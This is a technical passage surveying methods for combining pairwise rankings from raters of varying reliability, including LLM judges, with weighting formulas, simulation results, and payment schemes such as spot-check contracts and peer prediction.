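Under this model, even a poor rater orders very unequal pairs correctly, which is plausible for people who look at the items but judge them roughly. Crowd-BT seems to better describe people who sometimes click without looking. A good rater's mistake on an obvious pair also distorts the noise model's estimates more than Crowd-BT's, because the noise model gives such a mistake almost no probability. The noise model's main practical advantage is that it extends naturally to raters who rank three or more items at once.

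Crowd-BT and the noise model perform almost equally well. Jin and colleagues simulated nine raters, three of them malicious, who compared 20 items. In a typical case with plenty of data, Kendall's tau was 0.66 for the plain Bradley–Terry model, 0.931 for Crowd-BT and 0.932 for the noise model. With a quarter as many answers and less accurate raters, the averages for both Crowd-BT and the noise model fell to about 0.71, and the results varied greatly between runs. The averages and the spread are what one would expect if about one run in 20 produced a reversed ranking. Both methods start by treating every rater as reliable, and this can fail with sparse data even when two thirds of the raters are honest.

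Jin and colleagues also had 199 online workers compare the populations of 15 countries. The plain model ordered 92 of the 105 pairs correctly, Crowd-BT 93 and the noise model 94. Each figure is the method's best result over several strengths of regularisation, and an organiser without the true ranking couldn't have known which strength to choose.

Another approach estimates reliabilities directly from how often raters agree. For two raters with reliabilities p and q, twice their expected agreement rate minus one equals $(2p-1)(2q-1)$. Suppose three raters judge many of the same pairs, and the first agrees with the second 74% of the time and with the third 66%, while the second and third agree 62% of the time. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and

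$$(2p_1-1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64.$$

The first rater's reliability is therefore 0.9 or 0.1. The agreement rates determine how far it is from 0.5, and switching from one square root to the other reverses the ranking.

With many raters, each one's reliability can be estimated from their agreement with every other rater, but malicious raters will distort some of these estimates. Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, therefore discard the highest and lowest estimates for each rater, average the rest, and repeat until the values settle. They determine the signs afterwards. They estimate that the method can tolerate about 16% malicious raters in a crowd as large as the world's population, and a higher share in smaller crowds.

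They tested the method on 17 datasets of crowdsourced labels by corrupting randomly chosen workers. It made the fewest errors on 16 of them, and on several large datasets it was the only one that still worked when about half the workers were corrupted. On the remaining dataset, the ordinary workers seemed unreliable. Without corrupted workers, other methods sometimes did better. The method produces labels, so an organiser who wants a ranking must still combine the labels for separate pairs.

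All these methods need enough answers from each rater to estimate his reliability, and they go wrong if raters don't behave as the model assumes. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, avoid both problems by not estimating reliabilities. Their maximum-score method chooses the ranking that agrees with as many of the raters' pairwise orderings as possible. If every rater has ranked every item, this is the Kemeny ranking, but the method can also use answers from raters who have judged only two items. They search for this ranking by starting from an approximate ranking and rearranging three neighbouring items at a time.

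The maximum-score method assumes that every rater is more likely to order any given pair correctly than incorrectly. A rater's accuracy can vary widely between pairs and need not depend on how far apart the items are. In simulations with 100 items and 10,000 raters who judged one pair each, Zhang and Chen made pairs from different halves of the ranking harder to judge than pairs within the same half. The maximum-score method put 1.7% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 8.7% for the Bradley–Terry model. When the answers followed the Bradley–Terry model, the maximum-score method did worse, with 6.5% of pairs in the wrong order compared with 3.8%.

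It suits large crowds whose members are all at least slightly better than chance, especially if each gives only a few answers. It does not protect against malicious raters, because it counts their answers like everyone else's.

### Reliability of language-model judges

Developers often use several language models as judges to compare other models' answers, and these judges differ in quality. Qian and colleagues estimate this quality with BT-σ, a variant of the Bradley–Terry model that divides the score difference by a number $\sigma_k$ for each judge k. A judge with a small $\sigma_k$ responds strongly to small differences and has more influence on the ranking.

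The method uses the probability that a judge assigns to each answer being better, which contains more information than just the judge's choice. Qian and colleagues first ask the judge about the answers in both orders and average the results, to correct for the effect of order. If a judge gives a 70% chance to whichever answer comes first, each answer averages 50%, which indicates no preference. They report that BT-σ consistently beat both a plain average of the judges' probabilities and a correction that requires human labels.

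The value of $\sigma_k$ is meaningful only relative to those of other judges. With a single judge, doubling $\sigma_k$ and all the scores leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The value also depends on both accuracy and confidence, so a judge that orders every pair correctly but never reports more than 60% confidence will get a larger $\sigma_k$ than an equally accurate judge that reports 95%.

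*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same model for judges that only pick a winner. In its simulations, the plain Bradley–Terry model, which ignores differences between judges, produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true scores less than 95% of the time, and this got worse with more data. The intervals became narrower while the bias remained, so the ranking looked more certain without becoming more accurate. When the model accounted for differences between judges, the intervals contained the true scores close to 95% of the time and were also narrower.

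Xu and colleagues proved that, apart from the scale and zero point of the scores, the judgments leave open only the ambiguity that affects Crowd-BT. They remove it by requiring every judge's accuracy parameter to be positive, on the grounds that language models rarely behave adversarially. The method therefore can't use the information in a judge's reversed judgments and can at best ignore them. If most judges preferred worse answers, it would still return a ranking in which they look reliable. As Xu and colleagues note, the parameter measures how strongly a judge follows the estimated ranking, which may be wrong.

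*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies the Dawid–Skene model to language-model judges and chooses the direction that agrees with the majority vote. It uses the model's uncertainty about each verdict to find those most likely to be wrong. Reversing the direction leaves this uncertainty unchanged, so it can't be used to detect a completely reversed set of verdicts.

Total reversal is unlikely with today's judges, but shared bias is a danger. The Dawid–Skene model assumes that judges err independently, and so do the usual ways of fitting the other models. If three of five judges favour longer answers, they will agree with each other more than their accuracy justifies. The method will then overestimate their reliability, give them more weight and move long answers up the ranking.

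A small set of human judgements can expose such a bias, as long as it includes pairs in which the shorter answer is better. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that, when human labels are limited, adjusting the whole panel's output to match those labels usually worked better than keeping only the judges that scored highest on them.

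## Lowering a rater's weight, reversing the answers or excluding the rater

After estimating the raters' reliability, an organiser has to choose a weight for each of them. A lower but still positive weight reduces a rater's influence, a weight of zero excludes him, and a negative weight reverses his answers. If a true ranking exists and raters err independently, an exact formula gives the best weight.

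### The best weight when reliability is known

Suppose some raters put A above B, the others put B above A, and neither order was more likely beforehand. Rater k has a known reliability $p_k$. If A is better, the probability of this exact split is the product of $p_k$ for everyone who chose A and $1-p_k$ for everyone who chose B. If B is better, the two factors change places. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the odds that A is better:

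$$\prod_{k \text{ chose } A}\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} \;\times \prod_{k \text{ chose } B}\frac{1-p_k}{p_k}.$$

The organiser should choose A if these odds exceed 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so he can give each rater the weight

$$w_k = \log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

and choose the side with the larger total. No rule can be right more often, because this one picks the more probable order for every possible split. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, published the result for group decisions. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, found it independently and then learned that researchers in pattern recognition already knew the mathematics.

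With natural logarithms, a rater with a reliability of 0.8 gets a weight of 1.39, and one with a reliability of 0.6 gets 0.41. The more reliable rater therefore outweighs three of the less reliable ones, whose weights total 1.22, but not four. A rater who guesses at random has a reliability of 0.5 and gets a weight of zero. A rater with a reliability of 0.2 gets −1.39, so his vote for A counts as a vote for B, and he is as useful as a rater who is right 80% of the time.

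Weak raters can help even when much better ones are available. Shapley and Grofman consider two raters with a reliability of 0.9 and three with 0.6. One of the good raters alone is right 90% of the time, but a simple majority of all five is right only 87.7% of the time. With the best weights, the group is right 92.7% of the time. These weights prevent the weaker raters from overruling the two good ones when those agree, but let them break the tie when the good ones disagree.

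A rater's weight depends only on his own reliability, so the organiser needn't recalculate it when others join or leave. How often he affects the result does depend on the others. If two raters have a reliability of 0.6, a third with reliability p outweighs them both when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^2 = 2.25, \quad\text{so}\quad p > \frac{9}{13} \approx 0.69.$$

Above this threshold, the other two can never change the result, and the third rater should decide alone. At a reliability of 0.8, he is right 80% of the time, while a majority of the three is right 74.4% of the time. Below the threshold, equal votes are best. At a reliability of 0.65, the majority is right 67.2% of the time and the third rater alone 65%.

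*Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* sets out when equal votes are the best rule, either for the whole group or for only its most competent members. For an odd number of raters who are all better than chance, equal votes for the whole group are best exactly when the least reliable raters who could form a bare majority have at least as much combined weight as the rest. Five raters whose reliabilities all lie between 0.65 and 0.70 always meet this condition, so the organiser gains nothing by weighting them differently.

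The table shows the chance that the group orders a pair correctly when two more raters join three who each have a reliability of 0.8.

| Reliability of the two extra raters | Equal votes for all five | Extra raters excluded | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 90.8% | 89.6% | 90.8% |
| 0.6 | 86.9% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| 0.5 | 82.4% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| 0.2 | 65.4% | 89.6% | 94.2% |

If the extra raters are right less than two thirds of the time, excluding them works better than giving them equal votes. This is true even of raters who are right 60% of the time, which is better than chance. Reversing their answers works better than excluding them only if they are wrong more than two thirds of the time.

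### Weighted rankings

The same weights work for whole rankings. Suppose that rater k reports the ranking $\pi_k$ and orders each pair correctly with probability $p_k$. Every pair on which a candidate ranking $\pi$ disagrees with his report makes that candidate less probable by a factor of $(1-p_k)/p_k$. The most probable true ranking is therefore the one that minimises

$$\sum_k w_k\, d(\pi,\pi_k),$$

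where d is the Kendall distance. This is a Kemeny ranking in which some raters count more than others. *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery* (2019) reports that these weights give an outcome that is at least approximately optimal when the reliabilities are known. Weighting doesn't make the ranking easier to find, and *Rank aggregation for non-stationary data streams* (2019), which weights voters by its confidence in them, turns to approximate methods as well. A negative weight has the same effect as turning the rater's ballot upside down and giving it a positive weight.

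Excluding the ballots of the two colluders (r6 and r7) from the seven puts B ahead of C by 3 to 2 and restores the true order, A B C D. Reversing those two ballots also restores it, with B ahead of C by 5 to 2. The choice matters more under the Borda count, where B and C tie with 8 points each after exclusion but B leads by 12 to 10 after reversal.

Wrongly reversing an honest rater's ballot also does more harm than wrongly excluding him, because reversal changes each margin by two votes and exclusion changes it by only one. Suppose the organiser excludes r6 and r7 but also suspects r1, who is honest. If he excludes r1 as well, B and C tie. If he reverses r1's ballot instead, C beats B by 3 to 2 and the ranking goes back to A C B D.

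### When the weights are estimates

An organiser rarely knows a rater's reliability. If he estimates it from ten test comparisons and the rater gets all ten right, the estimate is 1 and the weight is infinite. No number of raters with finite weights could then outvote this one. But a rater with a true reliability of 0.8 has an 11% chance of a perfect score.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, point out that no rule is best for every possible set of unknown reliabilities. There is a best rule if the organiser can describe in advance how reliability varies among his raters. They describe it with a beta distribution, which in effect adds $\alpha$ right answers and $\beta$ wrong ones to everyone's record. A rater who gets k of m tests right then has the weight

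$$\log\frac{\alpha+k}{\beta+m-k}.$$

The added answers shrink the estimate towards the crowd's average, and they matter less as the record grows. The table gives the weights after ten tests.

| Right answers out of ten | Nothing added | One right and one wrong added | Eight right and two wrong added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | infinite | 2.40 | 2.20 |
| 8 | 1.39 | 1.10 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |
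| 3 | −0.85 | −0.69 | 0.20 |
| 0 | minus infinity | −2.40 | −0.41 |

Adding one right and one wrong answer to each rater's test results assumes that every reliability from 0 to 1 is equally common, which is too pessimistic for most crowds. It gives untested raters no weight and reverses the answers of anyone who gets fewer than half the tests right, as 38% of guessers do. In a crowd with an average reliability of 0.8, adding eight right answers and two wrong ones is more sensible. A rater's weight then becomes negative only if he gets fewer than two tests right.

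For very short records, Berend and Kontorovich also consider a cautious weight, which is the share of right answers minus one half. In simulations with five raters whose reliabilities varied uniformly from 0 to 1, the unadjusted log-odds weights became more accurate than the cautious weight after about 60 test answers per rater. The shrunken weights did best throughout, as expected, because the simulation drew the raters from the distribution that those weights assume. When the reliabilities were chosen to put the cautious weight at the greatest disadvantage, the unadjusted weights overtook it after about 13 answers. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that, even with known reliabilities, using the cautious weight instead of log-odds weights never lowers accuracy by more than about six percentage points.

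Weighting raters by poor estimates of their reliability can be less accurate than giving them equal votes. Suppose three raters each have a reliability of 0.7, so that their majority is right 78.4% of the time. If the organiser gives each rater five tests and uses unadjusted weights, there is a 35% chance that exactly one rater gets all five right. That rater then decides every comparison alone, and accuracy falls to 70%. If the organiser had added seven right answers and three wrong ones to each record, the other two raters could still outvote that rater with scores of four and three out of five.

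Shrinking corrects for luck in a short record, but a rater may also score well because the tests were too easy or because he recognised them. An organiser can guard against this by capping the weights. If he caps reliability at 0.95, the largest weight is 2.94, and eight raters with a reliability of 0.6 can outvote any single rater. With a cap of 0.999, it would take 18 of them.

Negative weights need a stricter limit because a malicious rater who expects reversal can exploit it. He can answer wrongly until he has a negative weight, then tell the truth about the pairs he cares about. If his weight is −1.39, his truthful vote for A over D counts for D as much as the vote of a rater with a reliability of 0.8. He could gain the same influence by passing the tests and lying later, but exclusion would end that influence once the organiser noticed him, while reversal lets him keep it.

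Automatic reversal, as in Crowd-BT, therefore suits raters who have misread the instructions better than it suits saboteurs. Someone who picked the worse item because he misunderstood the question has no reason to change his behaviour when his answers are reversed, and the organiser can ask him whether he misunderstood. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* makes a similar distinction for language-model judges. Reversal works in its theory, but in practice the paper recommends filtering out judges that reliably perform below chance.

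### Raters who share errors

The log-odds formula treats each rater's answer as independent evidence. Suppose three accounts run the same language model, which has a reliability of 0.7, and always give the same answer. The formula gives that answer odds of 12.7 to 1, although one answer from the model justifies only 2.3 to 1. The three accounts therefore outvote a person with a reliability of 0.8, whose answer should prevail because it justifies odds of 4 to 1.

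Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting such raters into blocs. The organiser finds the best way to combine the answers within each bloc, estimates how reliable the bloc's verdict is, and weights that verdict as if it came from one rater. Shapley and Grofman expect this to work well even if the blocs are slightly correlated with each other.

Shared errors probably explain why excluding judges improved accuracy in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*. In one experiment, 38 language-model judges compared pairs of answers, one of which was objectively correct. The paper used half of the 350 pairs to estimate each judge's accuracy and the other half to test the combined verdicts. A simple majority was right 70.4% of the time. Weighting all the judges by shrunken log-odds raised this to 73.9%, and using the same weights for only the three most accurate judges raised it to 80.3%. In a second experiment, with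 104 judges and 2,985 pairs, the figures were 90.2%, 93.6% and 95.7%. Discarding 35 of the 38 judges could not have helped if the judges had erred independently and the weights had been accurate.

The paper advises keeping the whole panel when probabilities are adjusted to match known answers, but its results for those probabilities are hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. It reports an average log loss of 0.016 for the 38 judges after this adjustment, which is possible only if at least 97.7% of the verdicts are right. The adjustment should not be able to raise accuracy that far from 73.9% unless the correct answer nearly always carried the same label, in which case it would be learning which label is usually correct instead of how far to trust the judges. For an organiser who only wants the right order, the accuracy figures are the better guide, and they support exclusion.

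### Studies of selected crowds

Researchers have mostly studied exclusion with numerical estimates and forecasts. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, an early draft of a paper published in 2014, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) compared averaging everyone's answers, following the person with the best record, and averaging the answers of a few people with good records. They used 40 datasets in which nearly 1,400 people had estimated quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, and about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators from 1969 to 2009. The table gives each strategy's error as a share of the average individual's error. The figures for small crowds are averages over groups of two to ten people.

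| Strategy | Estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Follow the best person on the latest question | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Follow the best person on the record so far | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Average a small crowd chosen on the latest question | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Average a small crowd chosen on the record so far | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Relying on one person was the worst strategy in both columns, because a good record depends a lot on luck. Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of about 50 economists in a Wall Street Journal survey for the second half of 2005. For the next half-year, his forecasts ranked 34th for growth and 32nd for inflation. Small crowds did about as well as the full crowd or somewhat better. For the estimates, a small crowd clearly beat the full one only if the researchers used the whole record and kept at least seven people.

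People who choose a small crowd by their own judgment tend to make it too small. Mannes and colleagues paid 80 students to choose repeatedly among the forecasts of 11 economists, and only 16 beat a policy of always averaging all 11. Students who could combine any number of economists most often picked two. The best fixed policy was to average the top six, but it reduced the error only from 0.48 to 0.46 percentage points.

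The published version covered 90 datasets and recommended averaging the opinions of the five people with the best recent records. According to Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, the strategy is for cases with 30, 40 or 100 opinions and a past record to rank them by. A committee of five has too few people to exclude any without good reason.

A good record can also be uninformative, because someone who answers only easy questions will score well without adding anything. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014) measures each person's contribution, which is the average difference between the crowd's score with and without that person. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 90%, 90% and 30%, and it happens. Their average is 70%, which scores 91 out of 100 on the paper's scale. Without the third person, the crowd would have scored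 99, so his contribution for this event is −8. Without one of the other two, it would have scored 84, so each of them contributes 7. The method excludes everyone whose average contribution is not positive and weights the others by their average contributions.

Budescu and Chen tested this on 104 political, military and economic events that 1,233 volunteers had forecast. They calculated contributions for the 420 people who had made at least ten forecasts, and 220 of those people had positive contributions. They scored each event using weights calculated from all the other events.

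| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Equal weights for all 420 | 83.7 |
| Equal weights for the 220 positive contributors | 86.5 |
| Contribution weights for the 220 | 88.3 |
| Weights based on each person's own past score, all 420 | 77.4 |

Exclusion alone produced about 60% of the gain. Weighting people by their own past scores did worse than ignoring the scores. Contribution weights based only on earlier results raised the average score on 90 later events from 83.6 to 87.9 and did better than equal weights on 71 of them. Budescu and Chen call this a 39% improvement, but it closes only 26% of the gap between 83.6 and a perfect 100. Contribution weighting did worse than equal weights on the 16 economic events.

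Their second study used professional forecasts of European inflation from 1999 to 2011. Weighting forecasters by their contribution raised the average score from 57.9 to 61.0, and giving equal weight to only the six best contributors raised it to 62.6. With fewer than three contributors, the score fell below that of the full crowd. In groups of fewer than 16, equal weights worked better than contribution weights. The score for six is somewhat flattering, because the researchers chose that number using the same data. Forecasts of economic growth were no better than giving every outcome the same probability, and neither excluding nor weighting forecasters made them useful.

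Later work also supports selection when there is a long record of skill. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, could identify better small crowds in advance among millions of fantasy soccer players. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found that elite forecasters improved accuracy in both prediction markets and polls, and recommends small, select crowds. Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, reserve individual weights for judges whose accuracy is known and stable, and note that weighting the best performers equally has worked well in practice.

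The people in these studies differed in skill, and few if any were trying to spoil the result. Also, when people estimate numbers, errors in opposite directions cancel, which doesn't happen in the same way when raters choose between two items. The results therefore support keeping several good raters more strongly than they support keeping any particular number.

### Choosing a response

The table gives rules of thumb for cases where a true ranking exists. More than one row can apply to the same crowd.

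| What the organiser knows | Number of raters | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individual raters | Any | Give equal votes and use a rule that limits damage |
| All have similar reliability, better than chance | Any | Give equal votes |
| Reliability varies, with 5 to 20 test answers per rater | Any | Shrink the log-odds weights towards the crowd's average and cap them |
| Reliability varies, with 60 or more test answers per rater | Any | Use log-odds weights with a cap |
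| One rater is much better than the others | Three to five | Let him decide alone if his weight exceeds the total of the others |
| Long records that predict later performance | 30 or more | Keep the best five to ten and give them equal votes |
| Some raters are clearly guessing | Two or three per pair | Exclude them |
| Some raters are clearly guessing | Many per pair | Lower their weights; exclusion adds little |
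| A rater is consistently wrong and has misread the question | Any | Confirm the mistake with him, then reverse his answers |
| A rater is consistently wrong and may be malicious | Any | Exclude him |
| Several raters make the same errors | Any | Combine their answers and count them as one rater |

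## Paying for effort while removing careless raters

A rater's reliability is partly his own choice, although weights and exclusion treat it as fixed. If the pay is the same either way, a rater earns more per hour by clicking through the items than by studying them. An organiser can change this incentive by making the payment depend on the answers. He can then use a single test to decide both whether to pay a rater and whether to include his answers.

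### A contract for crowdsourced ranking

Frangias and colleagues designed such a contract for an organiser who wants s raters to rank n items by comparing pairs. It has five steps:

1. The organiser works out the correct order of a few pairs himself. He announces how many he will check and how much he will pay.
2. Each rater decides whether to make an effort.
3. Each rater receives the checked pairs mixed in with many others and orders them all, without knowing which ones count.
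4. A rater who gets every checked pair right receives the full payment. One mistake costs him all of it, and the organiser discards his answers.
5. The organiser builds the ranking from the answers that remain.

The organiser can't observe effort. A rater who makes an effort is good with probability $\pi$, and a good rater orders every pair correctly. Everyone else is bad and answers according to a random order.

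The smallest payment that makes effort worthwhile follows from the chances of passing. With v checked pairs, a bad rater passes with probability $2^{-v}$. A rater who makes an effort passes with probability $\pi + (1-\pi)2^{-v}$, so effort raises his chance of being paid by $\pi(1-2^{-v})$. If he has d comparisons to make and each costs him $\psi$ in time and trouble, the payment must be at least

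$$\frac{d\psi}{\pi\,(1-2^{-v})}.$$

This is the cost of the effort divided by how much it improves his chance of being paid. As v grows, the payment approaches $d\psi/\pi$, so checking more pairs slightly reduces the payment needed to induce effort.

Each item may appear in at most one checked pair. A bad rater answers consistently, so if he puts A above B and B above C, he will also put A above C, and checking that third pair would add no information. When the checked pairs have no items in common, he has an independent 50% chance of getting each one right.

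If the organiser accepts a probability $\delta$ of ending up with a wrong ranking, he needs

$$v = \log_2\frac{2(1-\pi)s}{\delta} \quad\text{checks and}\quad r = \frac{\log(\delta/3n^2)}{\log(1-\pi)} \quad\text{raters per pair.}$$

The default case in the paper has 100 raters, 100 items, $\pi = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.01$. The formulas give 12 checks and, after rounding up, 10 raters per pair. A bad rater passes all 12 checks once in 4,096 attempts, so the chance that any of the 20 or so bad raters passes is less than 0.5%. The chance that all ten raters of a given pair are bad is about one in ten million. Every rater gets the same 12 checks, so doubling the number of raters adds only one check to the organiser's work.

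The organiser also has to divide 4,950 pairs among the raters without making each of them study all 100 items. Frangias and colleagues borrow a solution to the social golfer problem, which is to put golfers into new groups every day so that no two play together twice. Here the items are the golfers. The solution requires the number of items to be the square of a prime, so the organiser adds 21 dummy items to make 121. He can then split the items into 11 groups of 11 in 12 different ways, and any two items share a group exactly once. He divides the resulting 132 groups among ten raters, who ignore the dummies. Each rater gets about 13 lists of about nine real items, containing about 495 pairs in total. A rater can sort a list without comparing every pair in it, but the organiser must then hide the checked pairs inside lists too, because a lone pair among lists would be easy to recognise.

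In the model, the raters who pass are almost certainly all good, and good raters never contradict each other. If raters who passed do contradict each other in practice, the organiser drops the disputed pair, even if only one rater disagrees with the rest. He still pays everyone who passed, which leaves raters some room for error on the unchecked pairs.

The contract is worthwhile only if the organiser's time is much more valuable than the raters'. In the default simulation, a comparison costs the organiser 2 units and a rater 0.01. Making all 507 comparisons, including the checks, costs a rater about 5.1, so the payment must be about 6.3. With about 80 raters passing, the organiser spends about 530 units, including 24 for his own checking. Sorting the items himself would take about 920 comparisons and cost about 1,840. By the same arithmetic, doing the work himself is cheaper if a comparison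 costs him less than about 56 times what it costs a rater.

In the simulations, the break-even point was close to the theoretical prediction, even when raters' costs differed from the organiser's estimate by up to half. When the assumptions held, the organiser recovered all 4,950 comparisons. When he misjudged the raters' costs or their chance of being good, he still recovered almost all of them if he paid enough. With the other default values unchanged, the contract was worthwhile whenever $\pi$ exceeded 0.35.

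A second version of the contract allows for some raters finding the work more tiresome than others. The organiser estimates how much raters differ in this, decides how many he wants to motivate, and sets the payment just high enough for that number. Those who find the work too tiresome for that payment make no effort, and the checks remove them. This lowers the payment per comparison but increases the number of comparisons. If only half of the 100 raters make an effort, 40 will be good instead of 80, and the formulas require 14 checks and 29 raters per pair. Each rater's workload nearly triples. In the simulations, knowing how tiresome about 40 raters found the work was enough for the organiser to choose a payment that left him better off than doing the work alone.

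Frangias and colleagues assume that raters can't collude, so everyone can get the same checks. Raters who compared notes would soon see which pairs they all had in common. Giving each of 100 raters his own 12 checks would take 1,200 verifications, more than the organiser needs to rank everything himself. As a compromise, the organiser can verify 50 pairs and draw each rater's 12 checks from them, so two raters share only about three.

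### Careful raters who make mistakes

In the simulations, the raters' costs and their chance of being good vary, but good raters never make mistakes. Real ones do, and a rule that requires perfection then works against the organiser. Frangias and colleagues don't calculate this case, so the table below extends their payment formula to careful raters who err on 5% of pairs. The table is for a crowd of 100 with 80 careful raters and 20 random ones, on the assumption that effort makes a rater careful 80% of the time. The payment is a multiple of the cost of one rater's effort.

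| Checks | Errors allowed | Careful raters who pass | Random raters who pass | Gap | Payment needed | Careful raters removed, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 90% | 25% | 0.65 | 1.92 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 81% | 6% | 0.75 | 1.66 | 15 |
| 8 | 0 | 66% | 0.4% | 0.66 | 1.90 | 27 |
| 12 | 0 | 54% | 0.02% | 0.54 | 2.31 | 37 |
| 12 | 1 | 88% | 0.3% | 0.88 | 1.42 | 9 |
| 12 | 2 | 98% | 1.9% | 0.96 | 1.30 | 2 |
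| 12 | 3 | 99.8% | 7% | 0.92 | 1.35 | 0 |

When the organiser allows no errors, the gap between the pass rates of careful and random raters is widest with four checks. Further checks exclude few additional random raters but more and more careful ones. With 12 checks, the gap falls to 0.54, and 46% of careful raters go unpaid and have their answers discarded. Allowing two errors in 12 checks widens the gap to 0.96 and lowers the necessary payment from 2.31 to 1.30.

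The total bill hardly changes. Under the strict rule the organiser pays 43 raters 2.31 each, about 100 in total. With two errors allowed he pays 79 raters 1.30 each, about 103 in total. But the strict rule gives him the answers of only 43 careful raters, and pay depends on luck even for people who work hard. Raters who dislike risk would demand more than 2.31 to take part.

Allowing two errors weakens the guarantee against random raters, leaving a 32% chance that at least one of the 20 passes. One random rater does little harm when ten people judge each pair, but an organiser who wants the original protection can get it with more checks. A random rater has a 1 in 4,096 chance of making three or fewer errors in 23 checks, the same as his chance of making none in 12, and 97% of careful raters pass the longer test. Since everyone gets the same checks, the organiser has to do only 11 more verifications.

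The rule for disputed pairs also needs to change. If about eight careful raters judge each pair, all of them will be right only about two thirds of the time, so dropping every pair with any disagreement would discard about a third of the comparisons. A majority vote among eight such raters is almost never wrong.

An organiser who uses tests only for screening can choose the pass mark by weighing how many careful raters it excludes against how many random raters it keeps. If the test also determines pay, he should look at the gap between the two groups' pass rates, because it determines whether effort is worthwhile for raters.

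### Paying raters for agreeing with each other

When the organiser can't verify any pairs, because checking is too expensive or there is no true ranking, he can still pay raters according to how their answers relate to other people's. This approach is called peer prediction. Paying only for agreement is a bad idea, because raters who all click on the left-hand item agree every time without doing any work.

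Dasgupta and Ghosh, in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, corrected for this by subtracting the agreement that would have occurred anyway. A simple version uses the same subtraction as the score for exposing raters who copy a language model. A rater gains a point if he and a second rater agree on the same comparison, and loses one if his answer on another comparison matches the second rater's answer on a third. If the organiser shuffles the sides, answers to different comparisons match half the time, so raters with reliabilities p and q can expect

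$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

points per comparison. Two careful raters with a reliability of 0.8 expect 0.18 points each, while guessers and raters who always click left expect none.

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that working hard and reporting truthfully is an equilibrium, meaning no rater gains by being the only one to behave differently. They also proved that no other equilibrium pays anyone more, even if raters differ in ability and treat each comparison differently.

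However, some other equilibria are uninformative. If everyone else guesses, q is 0.5 and the formula gives zero however hard a rater works, so he may as well guess too. Dasgupta and Ghosh showed that a few trustworthy raters can prevent this, even if the organiser doesn't know who they are, but relying on them can be expensive. If 5% of raters are trustworthy with a reliability of 0.9 and the rest guess, a rater with a reliability of 0.8 expects only 0.012 points from working. To make his work worthwhile, the organiser must pay 15 times as much per point as when everybody works.

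Raters can also agree on something that takes no effort to see. If the task is to choose the better of two essays, they can all choose the longer one. They agree on every comparison, but their answers on different comparisons match only half the time, because the longer essay is on the left as often as on the right. Each rater earns 0.5 points, nearly three times what they would earn by reading the essays. Raters who all copy the same chatbot earn just as much.

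Spot checks don't have this weakness, because choosing the longer essay helps a rater only to the extent that longer essays are better. *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2019) compared many peer-prediction methods, backed up by some trusted evaluations, with a simpler scheme in which the organiser checks some answers at random, pays for those that are right, and pays for unchecked answers unconditionally. The simpler scheme gave stronger incentives while using fewer trusted evaluations.

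Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as very wasteful at the scale needed to motivate people. The waste depends on how large a reward the organiser can offer. If he checks one answer in ten, and effort raises a rater's reliability from 0.5 to 0.8, the reward at stake on a checked answer must be at least 33 times the cost of the effort for one comparison. This is affordable if a comparison takes a few seconds. An organiser who can verify any answers should therefore start with spot checks. Peer prediction is mainly for cases where he can't verify any, and even then he should consider what easy clue the raters might all follow.

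### Payments designed for rankings

Dasgupta and Ghosh's method applies to any yes-or-no question and takes no account of how comparisons are related to each other. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses those relationships. One rater compares A with B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. If the first rater prefers A, he gains a point if C beats B and loses one if C beats A. The reasoning is that if A is better than B, any third item is more likely to beat B than to beat A.

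In the Bradley–Terry model, for example, if A leads B by 1 and C is level with B, then C beats B 50% of the time and beats A 27% of the time. A rater who prefers A earns 0.23 points on average, and one who prefers B loses the same amount. No two raters need to judge the same pair, which suits an organiser with many items and few answers.

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes an even simpler payment for raters who submit whole rankings. A rater's score against another rater is the number of pairs of items they put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders. The rater's total is the sum of these scores over all other raters. On the seven ballots, the two perfect raters score 0, the honest raters who made a mistake score −2 and 2, the random rater scores −4, and the colluders score −12 each. The organiser can add a constant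 so that nobody's pay is negative.

The payment rewards truthfulness under three assumptions:

- Before looking, a rater has no reason to expect one item to be better than another.
- The errors don't depend on which item is which.
- Each rater is more likely to perceive two items in the right order than the wrong way round.

If a rater then sees A as better than B, others are more likely to agree with him than not, whatever else he has noticed about the items. The standard models of ranking errors meet the third condition, and raters may differ in accuracy. The first condition fails when some items are famous. For example, a rater who dislikes a film that everyone praises could earn more by ranking it highly than by ranking it honestly.

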